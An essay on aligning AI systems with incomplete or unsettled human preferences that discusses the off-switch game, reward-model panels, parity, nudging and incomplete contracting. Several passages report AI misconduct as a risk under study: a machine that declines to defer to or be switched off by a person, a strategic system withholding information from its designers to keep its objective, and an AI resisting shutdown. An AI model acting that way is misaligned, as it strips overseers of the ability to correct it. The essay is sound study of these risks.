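Benavoli and colleagues apply the result to the "off-switch game", an assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. The machine's objective is to maximize a person's utility, which it has to learn from their choices. When it finds a new option, it can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the option or switches the machine off.

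Deferring is valuable when the machine is uncertain and the person is reliable. Suppose doing nothing is worth 8 and the new option is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Acting is worth 5 on average, but deferring is worth 9, because the person will allow the option only if it is worth 10. Now suppose the machine is certain that the option is worth 10 and believes that the person makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time. Acting is then worth 10 and deferring only 9.8, so the machine will not defer.

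A machine with no uncertainty about a person's utility will therefore never defer to a rational person whose forced answers make them look noisy. Benavoli and colleagues simulated the game 1,000 times with ordinary noisy choosers, giving the machine 30 noisy preferences each time. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility, as a standard neural network does, never deferred, while machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

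They therefore propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and having the machine learn a set of utility functions instead of one. Their Proposition 5 shows that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, whether or not the machine is uncertain. This means that no other action is better when judged by the whole set of utility functions. If the person really does make mistakes and the machine has no uncertainty, deferring is still always dominated.

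The proposition shows that the machine may defer, but not that it will. Suppose the status quo is A and the machine proposes B+. The person allows a proposal only if they prefer it, so deferring leaves the world at A, while acting moves it to B+. Neither result dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that the machine takes no action when its options are incomparable, but this is an extra rule. A machine that picked any undominated action could move the world to B+ without asking.

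Their results also depend on several other assumptions:

- The machine's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, and it learns in the way that probability theory prescribes.
- The weights in Lemma 4 follow a particular distribution with a small spread. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of making forced choices have a similar effect.
- Answering the machine costs the person nothing. If it has a cost and the machine has no uncertainty, the machine will not defer even to a perfectly rational person.

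Benavoli and colleagues also show that a machine can learn two utility functions from choices. They simulated 100 choices among 60 options by a person who could keep more than one option from each set. The method recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. However, it assumes that no two options have exactly the same utility. This rules out ties in advance, so the method can treat keeping both options as a conflict between the functions and learn gaps from such choices.

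### Separate objectives and a panel of reward models

Wang argues that neither of the two standard ways of handling several objectives lets a machine recognize gaps, and calls this the Identification Problem. Self-driving cars commonly use one of them, the weighted sum. Their planning software combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single score for each route and picks the route with the best score. A single score can represent a tie but not a gap.

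The alternative is to compute a Pareto front, the set of options for which any improvement on one objective means doing worse on another. Researchers have done this for the allocation of donated livers. They simulated hundreds of policies, discarded those that were worse than another policy on every objective, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

Wang points out that two options both being on the Pareto front does not show which one a person prefers, if either. A bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges may both be on the front whether the person is indifferent between them, cannot compare them or clearly prefers one. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could also both be on a front if the objectives include preventing atrocities and eating cake.

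If a reward model gives two options nearly equal probabilities of being preferred, those probabilities don't show whether the person whose data it learned from is indifferent, uncertain or unable to compare the options.

Wang proposes a panel of reward models, each with its own complete set of weights. The panel works like the set of utility functions in the earlier examples, and the machine treats a choice as hard when the models disagree about it. A panel differs from a Pareto front because each model represents one permissible way of trading off all the objectives, not a single objective, so every model would put preventing the Holocaust above the cake.

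Nobody has shown that such a panel works in practice. Wang calls the proposal a conceptual exploration, does not test whether it is feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Wang separately addresses what to do after finding a hard choice.

The main difficulty is choosing the models. Christiano and colleagues already trained several reward models on different samples of the same answers, averaged the models' scores, and looked for new questions on which the models disagreed. This disagreement reflects a lack of data and should shrink as answers accumulate. In the example with A, A+ and B, enough forced answers would lead every model to the same scores, and the panel would unanimously rank B above A. Wang's panel needs models whose disagreement persists because people accept more than one set of weights, and forced answers do not show which sets people accept.

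A panel can also report too many gaps. Suppose someone is exactly indifferent between one apple and one orange. If the models give apples and oranges even slightly different relative weights, their rankings will differ, and the machine will report a hard choice. It will report a tie only where all the models use the same exchange rate. Like Armstrong's set of candidate reward functions, a panel also misses any conflict over z if none of its models includes z.

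### Whether people can say which kind of "no preference" they have

The simplest remedy would be to give annotators separate buttons for "equal" and "cannot compare". Wang objects that most people do not know the concept of incommensurability, and that distinguishing it from indifference or uncertainty takes careful conceptual work. Training a whole population of respondents to make this distinction is hardly feasible, and a small group of trained experts would not be representative.

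The laboratory evidence suggests this is too pessimistic for simple options, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants mostly used the two answers for different kinds of pairs, although they seem to have overused the answer for ties. The small-improvement test does not rely on annotators' vocabulary, but it adds a question for each pair, and annotators must still understand how the options differ.

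Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that asking better questions about preferences is enough. They argue that a single utility function is at best an approximation, because people may have several values with no common scale. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They recommend representations that allow gaps, such as a list of separate scores or a range of utilities for each option. They acknowledge that a simple reward function is compact and can guide new choices, whereas a long list of comparisons would take up a great deal of space and give little guidance on new ones.

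Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values. They suggest modelling a person who first evaluates the options by each value separately, then combines these evaluations as far as they can, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. They think learning from rewards suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. For general assistants, they would replace an individual's preferences with standards for the assistant's role that the people affected have agreed on.

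Wang replies that such standards can also conflict, so the same gaps will appear among them. Wang also expects preference data to remain important because it is abundant and because the alternatives tend to depend more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

The three-stage model explains well how someone can fail to rank freedom against security, since they have a view of each but no way to combine them. It is less useful for features that people have never thought about. The villager of 1700 had no evaluation of genetic privacy that could conflict with an evaluation of health, so a system that modelled the villager's decision this way would take only health into account.

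## How to act while people have no settled view

A machine that opened a public genome register in 1700 would not have gone against anyone's preferences. People then had no view on genetic privacy, so none of them preferred a world without the register. If the register also improved their health a little, it might seem to have wronged no one.

The running example has the same structure. People do not rank B+ = (10.1, 10) below A = (10, 0), so maximality permits a system to move from A to B+. Whether the system should do so depends on whether a change can be bad for people who have no view of it, and on what else the system could do.

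### Whether the change can harm anyone

The move to B+ harms no one at the time if harming people means leaving them with something they rank lower. But people can also be harmed in ways they have no view about yet. A careless doctor who cuts off a newborn's finger harms the child, who has no view about the finger but will almost certainly want it later. By that standard, the move to B+ becomes a harm if people later settle on a k below −0.01 and cannot go back. If they settle on −1, B+ is worth 0.1 to them, while A would have been worth 10.

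The comparison with the newborn is imperfect, because we can predict what the child will want but not whether people will come to regard z as good or bad. They may settle on k = 1, and a system that stayed at A for good would then have left them 10.1 worse off. So the chance that people will form a view later is a reason to postpone an irreversible change if they could still make it later, but not a reason to avoid the change altogether. Once someone has published a genome, nobody can make it secret again, but a village without a register can open one in any year. If the opportunity to move to B+ is about to disappear, staying at A is just as irreversible, so this reason to wait no longer applies.

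A different complaint is that the system decides something people should decide for themselves. Raskoff's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* develops this idea for nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented that predictably affect what people choose. People exercise what Raskoff calls "formative autonomy" when they close such gaps for themselves, by working out which of their values matters more to them or who they want to become. If a nudge steers someone with a gap between two careers into law, they may drift, remaining a lawyer without ever settling whether they wanted to be one. Or they may adapt, coming to prefer law only because it is now their life. Raskoff considers adapting arguably worse, because the preference then comes from the person who did the nudging.

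Raskoff's main examples are patients who already face a decision, such as whether to continue chemotherapy that is unlikely to work or to die comfortably in a hospice. The villager faces no decision about genomes. Inventions, migrations and the choices of earlier generations also change unfamiliar features all the time, and few people think each change wrongs everyone it affects. The complaint has more force against a system that could have explained the feature and waited, because that system takes away a decision people could have made. The complaint gives the system a reason to ask people first, even if they would have liked the result. Other reasons can outweigh it, since Raskoff accepts that some violations of formative autonomy are justified overall.

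Raskoff's point about adapting also affects how to judge the change afterwards. If people live with the register for twenty years and come to approve of it, they may approve only because they are used to it, so their approval is weak evidence that the system was right to open it.

One of the views open to people counts B+ as a disaster, because at k = −1 the move destroys almost everything they have. But at k = 1 staying at A gives up slightly more, so the worst case alone does not favour either state. Caution favours A only if losses matter more than missed gains of the same size, or if the possible losses are larger. There is some reason to think the possible losses are larger, since people have lived with z at 0 and know that it is bearable, but nobody has lived with z at 10. If k could be anywhere from −5 to 1, B+ could be worth as little as −39.9, while staying at A would still forgo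 at most 10.1.

### Four policies

The table compares policies by the value of the final state, judged by the k that people eventually settle on. The comparison assumes that people will settle on some k, with every value from −1 to 1 equally likely, and it leaves out the drawbacks of asking.

| Policy | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 | Average over all k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize with k = 0, which takes B+ | 0.1 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 10.1 |
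| Follow the inertia rule, which stays at A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B+ | 5.05 | 10.05 | 15.05 | 10.05 |
| Ask first, then take the better state | 10 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 12.55 |

The inertia rule prevents any loss compared with A, but it gives up a gain of 10.1 if k turns out to be 1. The coin toss has no advantage on average, but it needs no theory of what z is worth, and maximality permits either result.

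Asking first does much better than the other three. People keep A if k is below −0.01, which happens 49.5 percent of the time. Otherwise they choose B+, which is then worth 15.05 on average. The overall average is 0.495 × 10 + 0.505 × 15.05, or about 12.55, which is 2.45 more than taking B+ at once.

The 12.55 depends on treating all values of k as equally likely, but the ranking does not. Whatever k people settle on, asking leads to a state at least as good as both A and B+. So asking is still better for someone who refuses to put probabilities on k, as long as it is free and produces an answer.

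If people can go back, the system need not ask first. It could move to B+ at once, let people find out what they think of it, and return to A if they dislike it. If returning does not reduce welfare, this also averages 12.55, and people get the extra welfare sooner. If returning reduces welfare by 1 unit, people will go back only when k is below −0.11, and the average falls to 12.08. If they cannot return, the average is 10.1. A system should therefore be much more willing to try a change that people can undo with little loss of welfare.

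A reversible trial may also be the only way to learn what people think of experiences they cannot evaluate in advance. One village could try a register for a year, if its members can destroy the records afterwards. But the villagers may adapt to the register, so the trial may change the views it is supposed to reveal.

Economists call the wish to keep options open until one's preferences are clearer a preference for flexibility. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, point out that this makes sense only for people who expect to be able to compare the options by the time they have to choose. Otherwise, postponing the choice gains them nothing. In the table, the whole advantage of asking comes from the assumption that people will settle on a k.

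### Why a system cannot simply leave everything alone

The inertia rule is attractive for a machine because the machine can follow it without anyone stating a preference. But the rule protects whatever state the world starts in, and that state may be an accident.

Leaving z alone is also an ambiguous instruction when z is already changing. Suppose people are sending their DNA to ancestry companies, and a public register will exist within ten years even if the machine does nothing. The machine could keep genetic privacy at its present level, which would require interfering with a great many people, or it could stand back and let that privacy disappear. Either policy could be described as preserving the status quo.

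The better defence of the inertia rule is that people usually know from experience that they can live with the present state, and they can often leave it later. If neither is true of a state, already being in it is a poor reason to stay. A system that checks for untested levels and irreversible steps would often act as the inertia rule requires, but it would not have to preserve a state just because the world happened to be in it.

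A more serious problem is that every action changes countless features that nobody has considered. Suppose a project raises welfare by 0.1 and shifts each of 1,000 unfamiliar features by 0.001, and that a unit of each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If all the shifts turn out to be bad, they could lower welfare by up to 1 unit, ten times the gain. People therefore do not prefer the project to doing nothing, and the inertia rule forbids it. By the same reasoning, the rule would forbid building a road or planting a new crop, so a system that followed it strictly could do almost nothing.

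The worst case is extremely unlikely here, though. If each feature is as likely to be good as bad, and people's views of one feature are independent of their views of the others, the shifts will largely cancel. Their total value will typically be about 0.02 either way, and the chance that it outweighs the gain of 0.1 is far below one in a million. When one feature shifts by 10, as in the move to B+, nothing cancels, and the total is typically about 6 either way for the same gain of 0.1. This is a good reason to ignore many tiny, unrelated changes, but not to ignore a large change in one feature.

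This reasoning assumes that the changes are unrelated, but optimization tends to make them related, since project after project will lower any feature whose reduction frees resources for something the system values. A workable version of the inertia rule would therefore apply to the total change in a feature over all of a system's projects, and would take effect only when the feature was about to leave the range that people have lived with. The system would have to track features that nobody has asked it to. It can do this for a feature that nobody values, such as the number of people who can read a given genome, but not for one missing from its model of the world.

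### When asking is worth the cost

Asking people for their views takes time, and those who would benefit from the change lose out while they wait. If a genome register would help doctors cure a fatal disease, some patients will die during the debate.

In the example, asking is worth up to 2.45 units of welfare if it is certain to produce a settled answer. If the chance of an answer is only one in five, and the system takes B+ when there is none, asking is worth 0.49. Asking is also worth less when less is at stake. Suppose the change would raise z only from 0 to 0.2, so the system is choosing between (10, 0) and (10.1, 0.2). People still have a gap, because the second state is worse if k is below −0.5. But asking is now worth only 0.0125 more on average than taking the second state at once. Picking is quite defensible here, whether the system tosses a coin or takes the extra welfare.

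Fifty such choices about the same feature could still raise z from 0 to 10, so designers have to judge the stakes for the whole series.

Neth makes a similar comparison for people whose values are settled but hard to discover. They can give up some utility to learn their true utility function and then maximize it, or they can maximize a proxy. Learning the true function is better when they give up less than they would lose by maximizing the proxy. In Neth's example with a budget of 20, the best state has a utility of 6.64 and the proxy leads to 4.25, so learning the true function is worth up to about 2.4 units. Compared with staying at (3, 3), the proxy loses only 1.75. People who have not settled what they value might give up utility and still not form a view, so the comparison has to allow for that.

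In some settings there is no time to ask people what they prefer. Wang notes that a self-driving car might identify many hard choices on a single journey, and that handing each to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and cause accidents. The same probably applies to algorithmic trading and to some medical and military systems. Wang suggests concentrating on agents that make fewer choices and have more time for each. Decisions about large-scale changes to an unfamiliar feature will often be few and slow enough to qualify, since a government can spend a year debating a genome register.

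### Leaving the answer to people

In the poetry experiments, the wording of one question determined whether many students wanted to attend. A machine that asks people about z could likewise determine their answer by how it words the question. If the wording alone determined the answer, and people later formed an unrelated view, asking would average about 10.05, which is no better than a coin toss and slightly worse than taking B+ without asking.

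The system can reduce this risk by explaining the feature differently to several similar groups and not acting on any one group's answer if the groups disagree. This works only if the system does not choose the explanations to suit its own objective. Armstrong saw the same danger in letting a capable system choose its questions.

Ruth Chang's proposal goes further by treating the human answer as a decision rather than a report of an existing preference. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project led by Chang that uses simplified "toy" models. Most AI systems assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. The Parity Model adds a fourth result, the hard choice, which the system passes to people. For example, a hiring system might rate two candidates as on a par. The hiring committee then decides which values matter most, and its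 decision changes how the system ranks later candidates. The team is also building an app that takes individuals through the values at stake in their own hard choices and prompts them to say what they are prepared to commit to.

In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) explains how the system should learn from the committee's choice between a more productive candidate and one who is a more creative colleague. If the committee commits itself to productivity, the system increases the weight on productivity by the smallest amount that puts the first candidate ahead, without changing any ranking it has already given. If the committee instead chooses the first candidate without committing to anything, which Chang, like Raskoff, calls drifting, the system records the choice but continues to treat similar cases as hard.

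The same procedure could apply to the running example, where the smallest change that puts B+ above A removes every function with k below −0.01 and keeps the rest. People would then still have a gap between A and (9, 10), because (9, 10) is better only if k is above 0.1. If they merely drifted to B+, all the functions would remain, and the system could not infer that they wanted z to be high. A standard reward model would treat the choice of B+ as evidence that z is good in either case.

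Chang also argues that an accurate prediction of what people would commit to cannot replace an actual commitment. On Chang's theory, committing to an option gives it new value, so a system that acted on the prediction would be acting on a value that does not exist yet. Many philosophers would reject this theory, but they could still object, as Raskoff does, that the system had taken the decision away from the people concerned. With an unfamiliar feature, there may also be nothing definite to predict.

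A more basic limitation of the Parity Model is that it identifies hard choices by comparing options on criteria people have already supplied, so it can miss unfamiliar features. A system whose only criterion is ordinary welfare would rank B+ above A and have no reason to consult anyone. The model can help people settle a question once somebody has noticed it, but it does not help them notice it. Chang accepts that waiting for people would make systems that use the model too slow for some purposes, and regards this as a reason to keep AI out of areas full of hard choices.

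### When the gap does not close

People may consider a question at length and still have no view. Economic models differ on how common this is likely to be, largely because their assumptions differ. *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2019) describes a person who starts out unable to compare any of the options. At each stage of learning, exactly one more pair becomes comparable, and the person keeps all earlier preferences, which remain transitive. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a complete ranking takes six stages for four options and 45 for ten.

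One can prove that the possible learning histories are exactly the step-by-step ways of extending an empty ranking to a complete one. Three options have six possible complete rankings, and nothing in the model favours one over another. A person's final preferences therefore depend on the course of their learning.

The result that every gap closes follows almost directly from assuming that one more pair becomes comparable at each stage. If learning can stall, as Abul Naga and Papi allow in a variation, the person may never have a complete ranking. If the person can also change their mind, a later stage may reverse an earlier preference. The one-pair assumption also fits the running example badly. Someone who prefers B+ to B and then learns that A is better than B+ must, by transitivity, also rank A above B, so two gaps close at once, which the model does not allow.

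An unanswered question can itself be a burden. Arlegi and colleagues model people who dislike having to choose between options they cannot compare, and who sometimes prefer to have fewer options. They mention Sophie, the prisoner in William Styron's novel who must choose which of her two children will die and would surely have preferred not to have the choice. In one version of their model, a new option makes a menu worse if nothing on the menu is better than it and it is not better than any of the best options already there. Offering B+ to people at A would then leave them worse off, even if they refused it. In the other version, any unresolved comparison is a burden, even one between two options the person would never choose.

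The model is a set of axioms and does not measure how strong this dislike is. But it gives a reason not to bring every gap to people's attention, particularly when little is at stake or an answer is unlikely. For a large and irreversible change, the burden of deciding has to be weighed against letting a machine decide instead.

Wang says a system that has identified a hard choice could defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice itself. Resolving a hard choice, in Wang's sense, means forming a preference through deliberation, without learning any new facts. A person does this by reconsidering what they care about. If Sartre's student had reflected and decided to join the Free French, he would have become a somewhat different person, which would not have happened if he had tossed a coin.

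According to Wang, no known technology lets an AI agent change its own objectives in this way. Some systems adjust their reward functions, but under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem and is unsure whether anyone should try to solve it. An agent that could revise its objectives might do so in ways its designers did not want, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to keep some decisions about values for themselves.

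Wang mentions accountability as a reason to solve the problem. An agent that decides by a random draw is harder to hold responsible, because its choice does not depend on its objectives. But this matters only if AI agents can be responsible for anything, which most philosophers doubt. It also matters less for z than for a choice among values that people already hold. An agent that gave z a weight of its own choosing would be doing what Raskoff objects to, however carefully it deliberated.

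Chang and Wang disagree about when people may choose arbitrarily. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, allows a coin toss when options are incomparable, when the chooser is uncertain or when a concept is vague. When options are on a par, Chang holds that how they compare never justifies a coin toss, though saving time might. Wang thinks a coin toss is entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, though they are hard to compare, but unfitting for Sartre's student. For unfamiliar features, the size of the stakes is the more useful guide. The villager's options are not on a par, so Chang's rule for incomparable options would permit a coin toss even over a genome register.

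### Instructions that leave things out

All these policies require a system to recognize that its objective does not cover something. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a system's reward function with an employment contract. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts don't, because nobody can think of everything, extra terms are expensive to write and enforce, and the parties sometimes prefer to wait for more information and renegotiate. Designers leave things out of reward functions for much the same reasons.

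They illustrate the difference between people and machines with a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. After its training, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward function does not include vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase, because every contract also has implied terms, which come from law and custom. The worker has learned to predict these terms and knows that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, dismissal, a bad reputation or guilt.

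Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore recommend building systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a reason not to take them. They advise against writing a particular community's norms into the system, because norms vary too much with the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment for dying patients, nobody will care if the vase breaks. If the vase is sacred, the patients themselves may believe that breaking it will prevent their recovery.

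A system that learned a community's customs would avoid many mistakes about values its designers forgot to include. This would help less with z, because a community has no custom about a feature it has never thought about. A system that correctly predicted how villagers in 1700 would react to a genome register would have predicted puzzlement, not condemnation. More general customs might still apply. A house-sitter who finds a box of unlabelled papers does not burn it to make room, even if the owner has never mentioned papers, because people expect a house-sitter to ask before doing anything that cannot be undone. A system that learned this custom would have a reason to ask about z before anyone had a view of it.

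The economics of contracts also gives a reason to weaken the incentive to optimize. If a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, strong rewards for that task draw effort away from the other, so weaker rewards may be better. Similarly, a system that can measure welfare but not z would be rewarded for gains in welfare only weakly, so that an extra 0.1 does not justify large changes elsewhere. This makes such changes less likely but does not help the system tell a harmless change from a serious one.

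Designers can also ask later by giving a system a provisional objective and expecting to revise it once people have formed a view of z, much as parties to a contract renegotiate its terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a sufficiently strategic system might withhold information from its designers to keep its original objective. A system that gains from raising z would then have a reason not to tell people about z.

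Neth considers two further remedies for a flawed proxy, the first of which is to keep changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, given compactness, optimization reaches the best available state if the proxy always includes the features whose changes currently matter most and least, relative to the resources they use, and the system holds all other features constant. Neth objects that designers would have to know how much each feature matters in every state, and that with this knowledge they would hardly need a proxy. No such knowledge exists for a feature on which people have no settled view.

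The other remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop when things get worse, look for a better proxy and start again. This requires much less knowledge, since people need only notice whether their situation is improving, not by how much. Neth finds this plausible for public policy and AI, but points out that harm may appear late or have some other cause, and that an AI system might resist being switched off.

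People may notice nothing wrong when a feature without a settled value changes. As the system moves from A to B+, welfare rises and nobody has a view of z, so they see only an improvement. If they come to dislike z at 10 a generation later, stopping the system will not return z to 0. The remedy would have to respond to change as well as to loss, by pausing the system whenever a feature without a weight is about to leave the range people have lived with. People would then have time to examine the feature, and perhaps form a view of it, while they can still choose either state.
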